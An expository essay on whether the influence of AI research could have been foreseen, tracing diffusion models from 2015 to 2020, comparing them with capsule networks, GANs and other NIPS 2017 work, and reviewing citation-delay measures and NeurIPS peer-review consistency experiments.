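xₜ = √(1 − βₜ) × xₜ₋₁ + √βₜ × ε

Here ε is a random number with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and βₜ is a small number that sets how much noise step t adds. Suppose a pixel has the value 0.8, β is 0.02 and ε is 0.5. The new value is 0.990 × 0.8 + 0.141 × 0.5 = 0.863. The factor 0.990 shrinks the old value slightly, which stops the values from growing as noise builds up. If β stays at 0.02, after 100 steps the original 0.8 contributes only 0.29 to the pixel's value, and the accumulated noise has a typical size of 0.93. After 1,000 steps the original contributes about 0.00003.

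The network's task is manageable because each step is small. The mathematician William Feller showed in 1949 that the reverse of such a process takes steps of the same simple form, so the network has to estimate only two numbers for each pixel, the centre and spread of its likely previous values. To generate a new image, the computer fills a grid with random noise and applies the network's steps one after another. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues used 1,000 steps for most of their images.

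"Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics" addressed an old problem in statistics. A model flexible enough to describe photographs usually gives each image a score, and turning the scores into probabilities requires summing them over every possible image, which no computer can do. Diffusion avoids that sum by generating an image in many small steps, each with a probability that is easy to calculate.

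### Digits, dead leaves and bark

The team tested the method on handwritten digits, small colour photographs, close-ups of bark, two toy problems, and "dead leaves", which are artificial pictures of overlapping circles. On dead leaves it scored a record 1.489 bits per pixel, against 1.244 for the previous best model. On digits it scored 317 bits. A generative adversarial network (GAN), the rival method introduced in *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014), scored slightly higher at 325, and three other methods scored 309, 199 and 174. These scores measure how much probability a model assigns to real images, and they can be high even if the images it generates look poor.

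The generated photographs looked poor. In Quanta Magazine's *The Physics Principle That Inspired Modern AI Art* (2023), Sohl-Dickstein recalled squinting at the first outputs and thinking that a coloured blob looked like a truck. He was excited because he had never got so much structure before, but he doesn't think other people found the work exciting. GANs made better-looking images and were much faster.

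One result looks more important now than it probably did then. The team replaced a square of 100 by 100 pixels in a picture of bark with noise, and the model filled it in so that a crack entering from the left continued through the gap. To do this they had worked out how to combine a trained diffusion model with a second source of information, r(x), which is high for images that meet some requirement. Each step back towards an image moves a little further in the direction that raises r:

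new centre = old centre + variance × gradient of log r(x)

The model itself needs no retraining. Text-to-image systems also have to steer the process towards a requirement, although theirs is a written description.

### Reactions and aims in 2015

At least one specialist liked the paper immediately. In *Unsupervised Learning by Inverting Diffusion Processes*, written from the ICML conference in July, Ferenc Huszar (2015) called it "super cool" and one of his favourites so far. He also saw two drawbacks. He expected such models to be limited in depth, because after too many steps the noisy version would retain almost no information about the original image. Every step also had to work on a full-size image, though he guessed that this could be avoided by combining the method with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses data and then reconstructs it.

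His first concern turned out to be misplaced, since later designers deliberately add noise until almost no information is left. His second was well founded, and Stable Diffusion addresses it by running the diffusion process on a compressed version of the image, which an autoencoder of this kind produces. Huszar had identified the obstacle and the way around it seven years earlier, but he didn't predict any products or say that the paper would become important.

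In slides from a 2015 talk, Sohl-Dickstein presented the method as a way to learn from data without labels, which is useful when labels are expensive or nobody knows what to look for, with breast scans as an example. He gave much the same reasons two years later in the slides titled *Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Sohl-Dickstein, 2017). He foresaw that learning from unlabelled data would matter, as OpenAI's researchers did in the same years, but neither the paper nor the slides suggest that people would use the method to make pictures on request.

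### Song's independent route and Ho's redesign

In 2019 Yang Song, a doctoral student at Stanford, arrived at nearly the same method without knowing about the 2015 paper. In *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution*, Song and Ermon (2019) trained a network to estimate the score, which is the direction in which a small change would make an image more probable. A computer can then generate an image by starting from noise and repeatedly changing it in that direction, adding a little fresh noise each time. But nearly all possible grids of pixels look nothing like a photograph, so the network has no examples to learn from in those regions. They solved this by adding noise of many strengths to the training images, which spread the examples out, and by starting with the strongest noise when generating.

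Sohl-Dickstein noticed the similarity and emailed Song after the paper appeared. Jonathan Ho, who had just finished his doctorate at Berkeley, saw it too. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, kept the noising process of 2015 and changed the training. Because the noise from many steps adds up in a predictable way, they could jump from a clean image x₀ to any step t in a single calculation:

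xₜ = √a × x₀ + √(1 − a) × ε

where a is the product of (1 − β) over all the steps so far. The network sees the noisy image and the step number, and has to guess the noise ε. Its penalty is the squared difference between its guess and the true noise.

Ho and colleagues measured image quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of features that an image-recognition network extracts from generated and real images. A lower score is better. On a standard collection of small photographs, their model scored 3.17, compared with 25.32 for Song and Ermon's and 3.26 for the best comparable GAN in their table. Its score was worse, at 5.24, when the generated images were compared with photographs it had not trained on. They wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody had previously shown that diffusion models could generate high-quality images.

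The idea had received some attention in the meantime. Ho and colleagues cited two 2017 papers on related ways of turning noise into data step by step, and Surya Ganguli, one of the four researchers behind the 2015 paper, had worked on one of them. In November 2020 Sohl-Dickstein joined Song and others in a paper that treated both approaches as cases of one mathematical theory. In *Diffusion models*, Wojtowytsch (2026) credits that paper with making the method popular and dates the method's theoretical foundations to the 1980s.

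### What was missing in 2015

Ho and colleagues also trained versions of their model with different objectives. These experiments come close to showing what the 2015 method would have achieved with a 2020 network.

| What the network predicts | Spread of each step | Training objective | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the previous step | Learned | Full | 23.69 |
| Centre of the previous step | Fixed | Full | 13.22 |
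| Centre of the previous step | Fixed | Simplified | Training failed |
| Noise | Learned | Full | Training failed |
| Noise | Fixed | Full | 13.51 |
| Noise | Fixed | Simplified | 3.17 |

The first row is closest to how the 2015 model was trained. With a modern network, that method would have produced respectable images, slightly better than Song and Ermon's by this measure but not competitive with those from GANs. Predicting the noise made little difference by itself. The large improvement came from combining it with the simplified objective, which puts less weight on removing faint noise and so focuses training on the harder steps.

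A researcher judging by the 2015 measure would have rejected the simplified objective, because it slightly lowered the probability the model gave to real images, which Sohl-Dickstein's team had tried to maximise. Ho and colleagues found that more than half of the information counted by that measure described details too fine for people to see. Researchers introduced FID only in 2017, so no standard score in 2015 would have rewarded better-looking images.

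Ho and colleagues also took their network design from elsewhere. They used a U-Net, which shrinks an image to capture its overall layout and then enlarges it while restoring the details. Olaf Ronneberger and colleagues had published it in 2015 for outlining structures in biomedical images. Ho's team added self-attention and a way of giving the network the step number, both from the 2017 Transformer paper. The network in the 2015 diffusion paper also processed images at several scales, so its designers had understood the need, but they had weaker components.

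Ho and colleagues used specialised chips that Google provided through a research programme. Their paper does not isolate the effect of hardware, so it does not show how well their method would have worked on the computers of 2015. In 2020, generating each image still took 1,000 passes through the network.

### From research images to products

In 2021 Ho and Tim Salimans at Google, along with other teams, showed how to guide diffusion with text. A language model converts the user's description into numbers, which the image network uses as it removes the noise. DALL·E 2, Google's Imagen and Stable Diffusion all used this approach in 2022. These products therefore also depended on progress in language models that was unrelated to the 2015 paper.

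Ho told Quanta Magazine that the results were far beyond his expectations and that he wouldn't pretend to have seen it all coming. But his 2020 paper was more specific than that suggests. In its broader impact statement, he and his colleagues mentioned possible uses in art, photography and music, and warned that people could use generative models to fake images of prominent figures for political purposes. They presented fake images as a known risk of all generative models, so the warning was not much of a forecast about diffusion.

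By 2024 the method had spread well beyond images. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models in Six Simple Steps* (Turner, Diaconu and colleagues, 2024) lists video, proteins, new materials and weather forecasting among the method's successful uses, and *Generative Modeling Perspective for Control and Reasoning in Robotics* (2024) applies it to robots. Quanta Magazine (2025) still described diffusion models as the backbone of the best-known image generators, but they are no longer the only successful design. The image generator that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in March 2025 is autoregressive, meaning it builds an image piece by piece, much as a language model builds text.

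### Measuring delayed recognition

Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, proposed a measure of delay that works for any paper. They draw a straight line from the number of citations in the year of publication to the number in the peak year. For every year up to the peak, they take the gap between the line and the actual count, divide it by that count (or by 1 if the count is 0), and add up the results:

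B = sum over t, from 0 to the peak year, of (ℓₜ − cₜ) / max(1, cₜ)

where cₜ is the number of citations in year t and ℓₜ is the height of the line. The table works this out for an invented paper that peaks at 20 citations in its fifth year.

| Year | Citations | Line | Gap | Gap divided by the larger of 1 and citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
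| 3 | 2 | 12 | 10 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 12 | 3 |
| 5 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

The total is B = 18. A paper whose citations rose steadily along the line would score 0, and one that became popular quickly would score below 0. Ke and colleagues date a paper's awakening to the year when its citations are furthest below the line, which is year 4 here.

B can be sensitive to small accidents in the data. In *Forsaking your own*, Mir and Ausloos (2025) calculated it for a 1980 paper by Eugene Garfield on delayed recognition. Other researchers cited the paper only ten times in its first 25 years. Its annual citations peaked at 19 in both 2018 and 2023, so B is either 159.55 or 144.62, depending on which year is used as the peak. Database coverage varies even more, with one database listing 45 citations of the paper and another 205. B is also provisional for a paper whose citations are still rising, because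 each new peak changes the line used to calculate it.

### How common it is

Ke and colleagues applied the measure to 22 million papers and found no natural boundary between ordinary papers and sleeping ones. About one paper in a hundred scored above 33, and a few scored in the thousands. When they randomly reshuffled the citations among physics papers, the highest score was 30, so chance alone doesn't explain the extreme cases. They concluded that delayed recognition is not exceptional. Garfield had come to the opposite view by 2004, when he and Wolfgang Glänzel called delayed recognition a myth because nearly all significant research is well cited within three to five years.

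Much of this disagreement is about how long a delay must be to count as neglect. Mild delays are common, but long neglect followed by lasting success is very rare. In *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences*, van Raan (2015) looked for papers that received at most one citation a year for ten years and then at least five a year for the next ten. In engineering and computer science, about 1.16 million papers met the first condition, and 367 of them, roughly one in 3,100, also met the second. The diffusion paper does not qualify because it was neglected for only about five years.

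The most extreme cases often became important outside their own field. Of the 1,000 papers with the highest scores, about 80% received at least three quarters of their citations from other disciplines. Wayne Zachary's 1977 study of friendships in a small social group went almost unnoticed for about 30 years, until network scientists began using his data to test their methods. By contrast, the idea of diffusion came from physics, but machine learning researchers revived it, and other sciences took it up afterwards. Physicists have since become interested as well, and *Emergence of Nonequilibrium Latent Cycles in Unsupervised Generative Modeling* (2025) cites a 2025 paper in Physical Review X that applies nonequilibrium thermodynamics to diffusion models.

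### Does a long delay mean that nobody could have known?

Some discoveries are overlooked because people can't connect them to what they already know. The biologist Gunther Stent called such work premature. Others are overlooked until a later development makes them useful. In 1958, two chemists published a way of making graphite oxide. By Ke's measure, citations to their paper began rising sharply in 2007, three years after physicists isolated graphene, which can be made from graphite oxide. No reader in 1958 could have foreseen that use from the paper alone.

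The diffusion paper was not premature in Stent's sense. Huszar understood it within months, explained it in a short post and saw how it related to other methods. Much of what it lacked came later, including self-attention, a suitable measure of image quality and language models good enough to interpret a request. A reader in 2015 could hardly have predicted all of these, or when they would be combined.

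But part of the delay seems to have been avoidable. The simplified objective needed no new hardware, and it was inspired by denoising score matching, a closely related technique that Pascal Vincent had published in 2011. Someone could have tried the objective on the 2015 model, whose code was public, although it might have helped less with a weaker network. Few people had a reason to try, since GANs already made better images and were improving every year.

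A careful reader in 2015 had good reason to think the method promising. It could in principle fit any kind of data, it nearly matched a GAN on digits, and it avoided the known tendency of GANs to sometimes produce only a few kinds of image. That would have justified a modest research project, but not a bet that diffusion would overtake its rivals. The evidence was much stronger by late 2019, when Song and Ermon had produced good images with a method that Sohl-Dickstein recognised as closely related to his own. Anyone who knew both papers could then have guessed what to try next, and Ho tried it within a year.

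## Research of the same years that was expected to matter more

Attention, diffusion and the other techniques that reached deployed systems have features in common. For example, each built on earlier work and impressed at least one specialist early on. But the forgotten papers of the same years may have had these features just as often, so we can't tell from the successes alone whether a reader could have used the features to pick out these techniques.

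### A trait that most winners share

NIPS 2017, where both the Transformer and the Atari paper appeared, accepted 679 papers. Suppose that five of them became central to deployed AI, and that three of the five (60%) had some trait, such as a method that kept improving as networks grew. Suppose also that 40% of the other 674 papers, or about 270, had it. Someone who bet on every paper with the trait would have made 273 bets and won three:

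3 / (3 + 270) = 1.1%

A paper picked at random had a chance of 5 in 679, or 0.7%. The trait therefore carries some information, but 270 of the 273 bets would still have lost. The general rule is easiest to write with odds:

odds given the trait = odds before × (share of central papers with the trait / share of other papers with it)

Before considering the trait, the odds that a paper became central are 5 to 674. The trait multiplies those odds by 60/40, or 1.5, but a trait would have to multiply them by about 135 to make a paper more likely than not to become central. Even a trait that all five central papers had, and only one in ten of the others, would raise the chance to 7%. The number five is invented, but even with twenty central papers, the original trait would raise the chance only from 2.9% to 4.4%.

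Histories of successful techniques give only the numerator of that fraction, so estimating the denominator requires looking at papers that few people remember.

### The rest of NIPS 2017

One trait that anyone can check is how the organisers chose to present each paper. According to NIPS, 40 of the 679 accepted papers received a full talk (an oral) and 112 a short talk (a spotlight). The other 527 were presented only as posters. The event list of NIPS (2017) shows all three prize-winning papers among the orals and the Transformer among the spotlights, so the organisers placed the Transformer in the top 22% of accepted papers, but not in the top 6%. The conference's page for *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* lists it as a poster, and it appears in neither list of talks.

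The best-known of the prize-winners is Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm's paper on games with hidden information. Its method recalculates a strategy for the current part of a game during play. The method's most famous success came before the prize, in January 2017, when Libratus, a program that used it as a key component, beat top poker professionals. Brown later joined OpenAI and worked on o1, which also improves its answers by computing for longer.

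The other two winners mainly influenced researchers, and neither became a standard part of building chat assistants. According to the NIPS (2017) programme, the computation needed for the statistical test grows only in proportion to the amount of data, and the training technique takes into account how much a model's errors vary. The program chairs were rewarding good research, not forecasting products, so the papers' limited influence doesn't mean the chairs chose badly.

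Some papers that received neither a prize nor a talk came close to the methods later used in deployed AI. Bryan McCann and colleagues presented a poster on pretraining language systems by teaching them to translate. They compared their goal to what networks trained on ImageNet had done for computer vision. They were right that pretraining would matter, but the GPT models learned from ordinary text, which is far more plentiful than translated sentences.

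### Capsule networks

Geoffrey Hinton, one of AlexNet's three creators, had a spotlight paper at the same conference on a design he hoped would replace convolutional networks such as AlexNet. Convolutional networks apply the same small pattern detectors at every position in an image, so they can recognise a cup anywhere in a picture, but they need many examples to learn what it looks like from different angles.

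Sabour, Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*, grouped a network's units into capsules, each of which outputs a vector. The vector's length represents the probability that an object or part is present, and its direction represents properties such as position, size and tilt. A capsule for a nose uses learned weights to predict the vector of each capsule in the next layer, such as one for a face and one for a boat. If the nose and mouth capsules predict the same face, they probably belong together. The network rewards this agreement by repeatedly updating a score for each connection:

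new score = old score + (predicted vector · actual vector)

Softmax turns the scores into weights. Suppose the nose capsule's prediction always has a dot product of 1 with the face vector and 0 with the boat vector. Its weights are 0.5 for each in the first round, 0.73 for the face and 0.27 for the boat in the second, and 0.88 and 0.12 in the third. Sabour and colleagues used three rounds and pointed out that the procedure can be viewed as a form of attention.

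Their results on handwritten digits were excellent. The table gives the percentage of mistakes.

| Test | Convolutional network | Capsule network |
|---|---|---|
| Single digits | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Pairs of overlapping digits | 8.1 | 5.2 |
| Digits stretched or tilted in ways not used in training | 34 | 21 |

On single digits, the capsule network also had fewer than a quarter as many weights as the network it was compared with. But on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, seven capsule networks combined misclassified 10.6% of the images, about the same as the first convolutional networks tried on it. Sabour and colleagues partly blamed the photographs' varied backgrounds, which the network was modelling along with the objects.

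Hinton told the New York Times that he thought "history is going to repeat itself", meaning that capsules could matter as much as his earlier work on neural networks, according to the University of Toronto's *With latest AI research, U of T's Geoffrey Hinton aims to improve* (2017). He told Wired that the idea had long made intuitive sense to him but had not worked well until then, according to Futurism's *We’ve Finally Created an AI Network That’s Been Decades in the Making*. He was more careful at a Toronto technology conference, where he warned that "until it works on large datasets, you shouldn't believe it", as the University of Toronto's *How U of T's 'godfather' of deep learning is reimagining AI* reported. The capsules paper compared capsules to recurrent networks for speech recognition around 2000, a promising approach that still needed many small insights to overtake a mature technology.

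One reviewer of the capsules paper thought the idea "could really take off" (NIPS, 2017). Another asked whether ordinary networks, which were rapidly getting deeper, might learn the same thing without explicit routing. A third found it hard to judge the paper's significance from results on digits alone, asked how much computation capsules needed, and offered to change the verdict if the robustness to distortion also held on CIFAR-10. The Transformer and Atari papers had one NIPS reviewer each who similarly predicted wide interest, so having an enthusiastic reviewer did not set them apart from the capsules paper.

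The doubts proved justified. Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues reported in *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* (2023) that nobody had made the design work well beyond small datasets. The best related network labelled 60% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with about 90% for the best convolutional networks and Transformers. The researchers trained capsule networks in 121 configurations to find out why. In a typical network with several layers, most capsules sent their output to nearly the same places whatever the image showed, and many stopped responding. About seven of the 16 capsules in one middle layer remained active. The network therefore wasn't assembling parts into objects as its designers had intended. The researchers also cite a 2020 study in which removing the routing made a capsule network more robust to distortion, which casts doubt on the explanation for the most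 impressive of the 2017 results.

These findings are stronger evidence against one way of building capsules than against the idea that a network should represent objects as arrangements of parts. Hinton kept working on that idea, and in KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Pioneer Geoff Hinton on his Latest Research* (2021), he said his group had expected capsules to be easy to train with labelled examples but had since switched to learning without labels and to set transformers, which are related to the Transformer.

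Capsules were also a success by the usual academic measure, citations. Paper Digest's *Most Influential NEURIPS 2017 Paper* (2026), an automated ranking based on citations from papers and patents, places the Transformer paper first among that year's NIPS papers, the capsule paper 14th and the Atari paper 15th. Someone who had forecast only citations could have considered capsules and RLHF equally promising.

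### Neural Turing Machines

In October 2014, Graves and two colleagues at DeepMind gave a neural network a table of numbers that it could learn to use as memory. To read, the network takes a weighted average of the table's rows, as attention does. To write, it partly erases the rows with high weights and adds new values to them. All these operations are smooth, so ordinary training can teach the network what to store and when to look it up. The team called the design a Neural Turing Machine, after Alan Turing's model of a general-purpose computer. They reported preliminary evidence that it could learn simple procedures, such as copying and sorting, from examples of inputs and outputs. In 2016, DeepMind published an extended version in Nature that could answer questions about routes on the London Underground.

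The complete design never came into wide use, but its way of reading did, in the Transformer. Unlike the original design, a Transformer keeps every earlier word's vector, so it doesn't have to learn what to erase. Scratchpads later let language models write intermediate results in their own text. Graves and colleagues had therefore been right that networks would need external storage to carry out long procedures, although ordinary text turned out to be more practical than a special table.

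Learned memories may also be returning. The fixed-size memories in Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear remove old information before adding new. This is closer to the writing step of the 2014 Neural Turing Machine than anything in the original Transformer was.

### Generative adversarial networks

GANs had a much stronger claim to be the future of image generation. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced them in 2014. One network, the generator, turns random numbers into images, while another, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that an image is real. They train against each other on a single quantity:

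V = average of log D(real image) + average of log(1 − D(generated image))

The discriminator is trained to increase V and the generator to reduce it. If the generator becomes perfect, the discriminator can do no better than output 0.5 every time, which makes V −1.39. In 2016 Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, called adversarial training the most interesting idea in machine learning in ten years.

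By the end of 2017 many researchers had acted on that opinion. On the Wednesday evening of that year's NIPS conference, posters 98 to 118 all had GANs or adversarial learning in their titles. The Transformer paper was poster 124. The NIPS list also included seven spotlights and an oral on GANs.

The same titles also show the main weakness of GANs, that they were hard to train. Several concern whether training reaches a stable result at all, and one is about reducing mode collapse, in which a generator produces only a few kinds of image. But a reader of the programme could also have seen that many capable people were working on these problems. Betting on GANs was reasonable, because no other method in 2017 produced such sharp images. For several years they did produce the most realistic artificial faces.

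Diffusion models later replaced GANs as the main method because they were easier to train and covered a wider variety of images. GANs had been overrated as the eventual form of image generators, but the work on them still helped diffusion models. The paper at poster 108 introduced FID, the measure of image quality that Ho and colleagues used in 2020 to show that diffusion models had caught up with GANs. Stable Diffusion compresses images with a network trained partly against a discriminator, and developers have since used adversarial training to make diffusion models generate images in far fewer steps.

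### General agents trained from scratch

In December 2016, six months before the Atari paper, OpenAI launched a much more publicised project involving games. *Universe* (2016) announced a platform for "measuring and training an AI's general intelligence" on games, websites and other software. An agent would see the pixels on a screen and operate a virtual keyboard and mouse, as a person does. MIT Technology Review's *New Tool Lets AI Learn to Do Almost Anything on a Computer* (2016) reported that the platform would include more than a thousand games as well as programs such as web browsers. OpenAI hoped to develop a single agent that could use past experience to master unfamiliar tasks quickly, which it said would be "a major step towards general intelligence" in a statement quoted in IT Pro's *OpenAI teaches artificial intelligence with Universe software*.

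Agents that started with no knowledge struggled because they learned only from rewards they happened to reach. If booking a flight takes 20 correct actions in a row, with five plausible choices each time, random attempts would succeed about once in 95 trillion tries. Many games avoid this problem by awarding points along the way, but an agent learns little about booking flights from those points. OpenAI later dropped Universe in favour of a platform for old video games.

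Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI during this period, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025 that the years of reinforcement learning on games had been "a misstep". He said he had always doubted that games would lead to general intelligence, and had wanted an agent that could do something like an accountant's work. He was speaking almost nine years later, so he may remember his early doubts as stronger than they were. He also recalled that his own project, an agent that used a keyboard and mouse, was part of Universe, which suggests he objected mainly to the games and not to the wider aim of an agent that uses a computer.

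Companies have since returned to that wider aim and now sell agents that browse the web and use ordinary software. These agents start from language models, which have already learned what a flight is and what a button labelled "Pay" probably does, so they succeed often enough for reinforcement learning to improve them. In 2016 OpenAI correctly identified the problem and even the interface of screen, keyboard and mouse, but it wrongly expected that an agent could acquire general knowledge mainly by practising.

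"Misstep" also seems too harsh a word for the research on games, because work that used games led to RLHF. Christiano and colleagues needed Atari games, and the algorithms that could play them, to show that human comparisons worked with deep reinforcement learning. OpenAI trained InstructGPT with PPO, an algorithm introduced in a 2017 paper and tested there on simulated robots and Atari games.

### Could one have recognised the failures?

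Air Street Press' *who remembers capsule networks*, an essay on an investment firm's site, uses capsules and other disappointments as warnings for judging new methods. It argues that capsules were elegant in theory but needed a lot of computation and offered too little improvement for researchers to give up well-developed tools. The Transformer, by contrast, made good use of parallel hardware and solved a problem that bigger recurrent networks would not have.

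Some of this was visible in 2017. Vaswani and colleagues reported how much computation their training took, while a reviewer had to ask for the same information about capsules. As a general rule, however, the argument has the same flaw as an argument based only on successes. Diffusion was at least as elegant, and in 2020 it still generated images far more slowly than a GAN, so by Air Street Press's criteria researchers should have stayed with GANs.

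### Project Hindsight and TRACES

Governments were asking which research proves useful long before machine learning mattered to them. In the 1960s the US Department of Defense ran Project Hindsight, which traced improvements in weapons back to the research behind them. The study found that basic science had contributed little. Of the 710 contributing events its teams identified, about 9% were scientific research, and only 0.3% were research without a practical aim.

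The National Science Foundation, which funds basic science, sponsored a reply called TRACES. It covered civilian innovations such as the contraceptive pill and the video recorder, and found that about 70% of the key events behind them were research with no practical goal. Each agency's study supported the agency's own spending.

Neither study had to invent evidence to get its result. Project Hindsight counted only work done after the Second World War, a span of about 20 years. TRACES looked back 50 years or more, and much of the basic research it found dated from 20 to 30 years before the innovation, so the shorter study would have missed most of it. The studies also covered different kinds of innovation, and a better version of an existing missile probably draws less on new science than the first contraceptive pill does. TRACES therefore didn't refute Project Hindsight, even about basic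 science.

Histories of AI depend on their starting date in the same way. An account of ChatGPT that begins in 2017 mostly covers teams with stated aims, such as better translation or safer AI. One that begins in 1950 also includes Bradley and Terry's formula for paired comparisons, which they published 65 years before anyone used it to train an agent on Atari games. Both 1960s studies also started from successful innovations, so neither could show how much basic or applied research had not led to any innovation.

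In *Project Hindsight*, a 1967 article in Science, Sherwin and Isenson compared new weapons with ones that had done the same job 10 to 20 years earlier. They attributed most of the improvement to many innovations working together, and only 10% of those innovations had existed when engineers designed the older weapons. Even a well-informed forecaster then could not have listed the other 90%. Someone judging the Atari paper in June 2017 had a similar problem, because the Transformer paper appeared that month and the first GPT a year later.

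## How well reviewers, authors and language models predict a paper's influence

Project Hindsight started with finished weapons and traced the research behind them. To measure foresight, someone has to instead collect judgments of many papers when they are new and later check which ones became influential. Machine learning conferences make this possible because they keep reviewers' scores for thousands of submissions, including rejected ones.

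### The same papers before two committees

In 2014 the program chairs of NeurIPS, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, tested how much a paper's fate depended on who reviewed it. They picked 170 of the 1,678 submissions at random and gave each to two separate committees. Both committees finished work on 166 papers, with the results that Cortes and Lawrence reported in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021):

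| | Second committee accepted | Second committee rejected |
|---|---|---|
| First committee accepted | 22 | 21 |
| First committee rejected | 22 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 26%. If both had accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would have disagreed on about 37.5%, so the reviews carried some information. But each committee accepted only about half of the papers that the other accepted, and they agreed mostly on which papers to reject.

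The result surprised many researchers, although the median guess on a forecasting site the week before had been about 30% disagreement. Cortes had guessed 25% and Lawrence 20%. People had apparently not worked out what such a rate would mean for the accepted papers.

To find the source of the disagreement, Cortes and Lawrence treated each score as a sum of three parts:

score = quality that all reviewers see + the reviewer's general leniency + the reviewer's own opinion of this paper

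They fitted this model to about 6,000 scores and estimated variances of 1.28 for reviewers' shared view of a paper, 0.24 for leniency and 1.27 for personal opinion. After correcting for leniency, personal opinion therefore accounted for about half of the variation, 1.27 / (1.28 + 1.27). In a simulated conference with this much personal opinion and three reviewers per paper, committees agreed on about 63% of the accepted papers. The real committees agreed less often, but each accepted only about 40 papers in the experiment, so the difference could be due to chance.

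NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021, when it received 9,122 submissions. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) compared the two committees' decisions on 882 papers and found that they disagreed on 23% of them. Again, about half of the accepted papers would have changed with a different committee, so the conference's growth had not made the process noticeably more random. On 24 papers, both committees were unanimous but reached opposite decisions.

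The committees agreed least about which papers were best. One recommended 29 papers for a talk and the other recommended 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Beygelzimer and colleagues concluded that making the conference more selective would make it more arbitrary. If reviewers in 2017 agreed as little, it means little that the Transformer paper got a short talk and the Atari paper only a poster.

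### Scores and citations seven years later

Two committees can agree and both be wrong, so Cortes and Lawrence also looked up how often other researchers had cited the papers since 2014. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between the reviewers' average score and the logarithm of the citation count was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but not at identifying good ones.

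Part of this difference is a statistical effect of looking only at accepted papers. A correlation measures how closely two quantities vary together, so it shrinks when one of them hardly varies. Accepted papers nearly all have fairly high scores, and much of the small remaining difference between them is reviewers' personal opinion. If r is the correlation across all submissions, and u is the spread of scores within a group divided by the spread across all submissions, the correlation within the group is roughly

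r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

If scores follow a bell curve, u is about 0.49 in the top quarter and 0.73 in the other three quarters. With r = 0.30, the formula gives correlations of 0.15 for the accepted papers and 0.22 for the rejected ones. The observed correlation matches this for the rejected papers but is about two standard errors lower for the accepted ones. The restricted sample therefore explains some of the gap, but perhaps not all. The calculation is rough because committees don't go strictly by score and 584 rejected papers are missing from the data. Even with a correlation of 0.30, scores would account for only 9% of the variation in citations.

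The main score measured quality, and reviewers might judge influence better when asked about it directly. The 2014 form asked them to choose whether a paper could have a major influence on part of the community or was incremental and unlikely to have much impact. Among accepted papers, the answers had a correlation of 0.16 with later citations, which is small but probably not due to chance. The best predictor was the reviewers' confidence in their own reviews, with a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers feel more confident about clearly written papers, which other researchers may also find easier to use.

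One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Cortes and Lawrence don't name it, but it may be the knowledge distillation paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean.

### The distillation paper

Distillation trains a small network to copy a large one. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean noted in their 2014 slides, *Dark knowledge*, that people won almost all machine learning competitions by averaging the predictions of many models. They warned in the abstract of *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) that running many models may be "too computationally expensive to allow deployment to a large number of users".

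Their solution uses the large model's doubts as well as its answers. A handwritten 2 may look a little like a 3 and hardly at all like a 7. The correct label contains none of this, but the large model's probabilities do, and the small model learns to reproduce them. Since a well-trained model gives nearly all the probability to one answer, the team first divided its scores by a number T, called the temperature:

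pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / (exp(z₁ / T) + exp(z₂ / T) + … + exp(zₙ / T))

Suppose the large model's scores z are 10 for "2", 5 for "3" and 0 for "7". With T = 1 the probabilities are 0.993, 0.007 and 0.00005, so the small model learns almost nothing about how the digits resemble each other. With T = 5 they are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. According to Papernotes, a site with notes on AI papers, the method cut a small network's mistakes on a test of handwritten digits from 146 to 74, compared with 67 for the large network.

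Developers now use versions of distillation to shrink language models, to train models on text from larger models, and to make diffusion models generate images in fewer steps. For example, DeepSeek trained several smaller reasoning models on solutions produced with the help of its R1 model.

According to Blockchain News' *AI Model Distillation*, Dean wrote on Twitter in December 2025 that the 2014 conference had rejected the paper and that reviewers had thought it unlikely to have significant impact. As a co-author, he had first-hand knowledge, but he was writing eleven years later and the reviews are not public. His account fits the other records. Hinton and colleagues list the paper as a contribution to that year's deep learning workshop rather than the main conference. The phrase Dean remembered is also very close to the lower option for impact on the 2014 review form, so a reviewer may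 have just selected that option.

A reviewer could have defended that choice because the paper improved on an existing idea, much as the Atari paper did. Rich Caruana and his collaborators had already shown how to compress many models into one, as the abstract acknowledges. But the reviewers had unusually good evidence that the problem mattered. Unlike the diffusion paper, which didn't mention products, the distillation paper described a cost that any company with a large model and many users would face.

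### Authors' rankings of their own papers

Authors know their work better than reviewers do, but they overrate it. In a survey at NeurIPS 2021, the median author gave a submission about a 70% chance of acceptance, while the acceptance rate was about 26%. Co-authors who had written several papers together disagreed about which was better roughly a third of the time.

Asking authors to rank their own papers avoids the problem of general optimism, because they can't put every paper first. In January 2023, just after the submission deadline and before any reviews existed, the ICML conference asked authors with several submissions to rank them. *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (Su, Collina and colleagues, 2025) counted citations between July 2023 and November 2024, with usable data on 797 authors and 1,527 papers. The papers that authors ranked first received 20 citations on average, twice as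 many as those they ranked last. The ratio was about the same for accepted and rejected papers.

The team also compared authors with reviewers by separating each author's highest-rated and lowest-rated papers, first by the author's own ranking and then by the reviewers' final scores.

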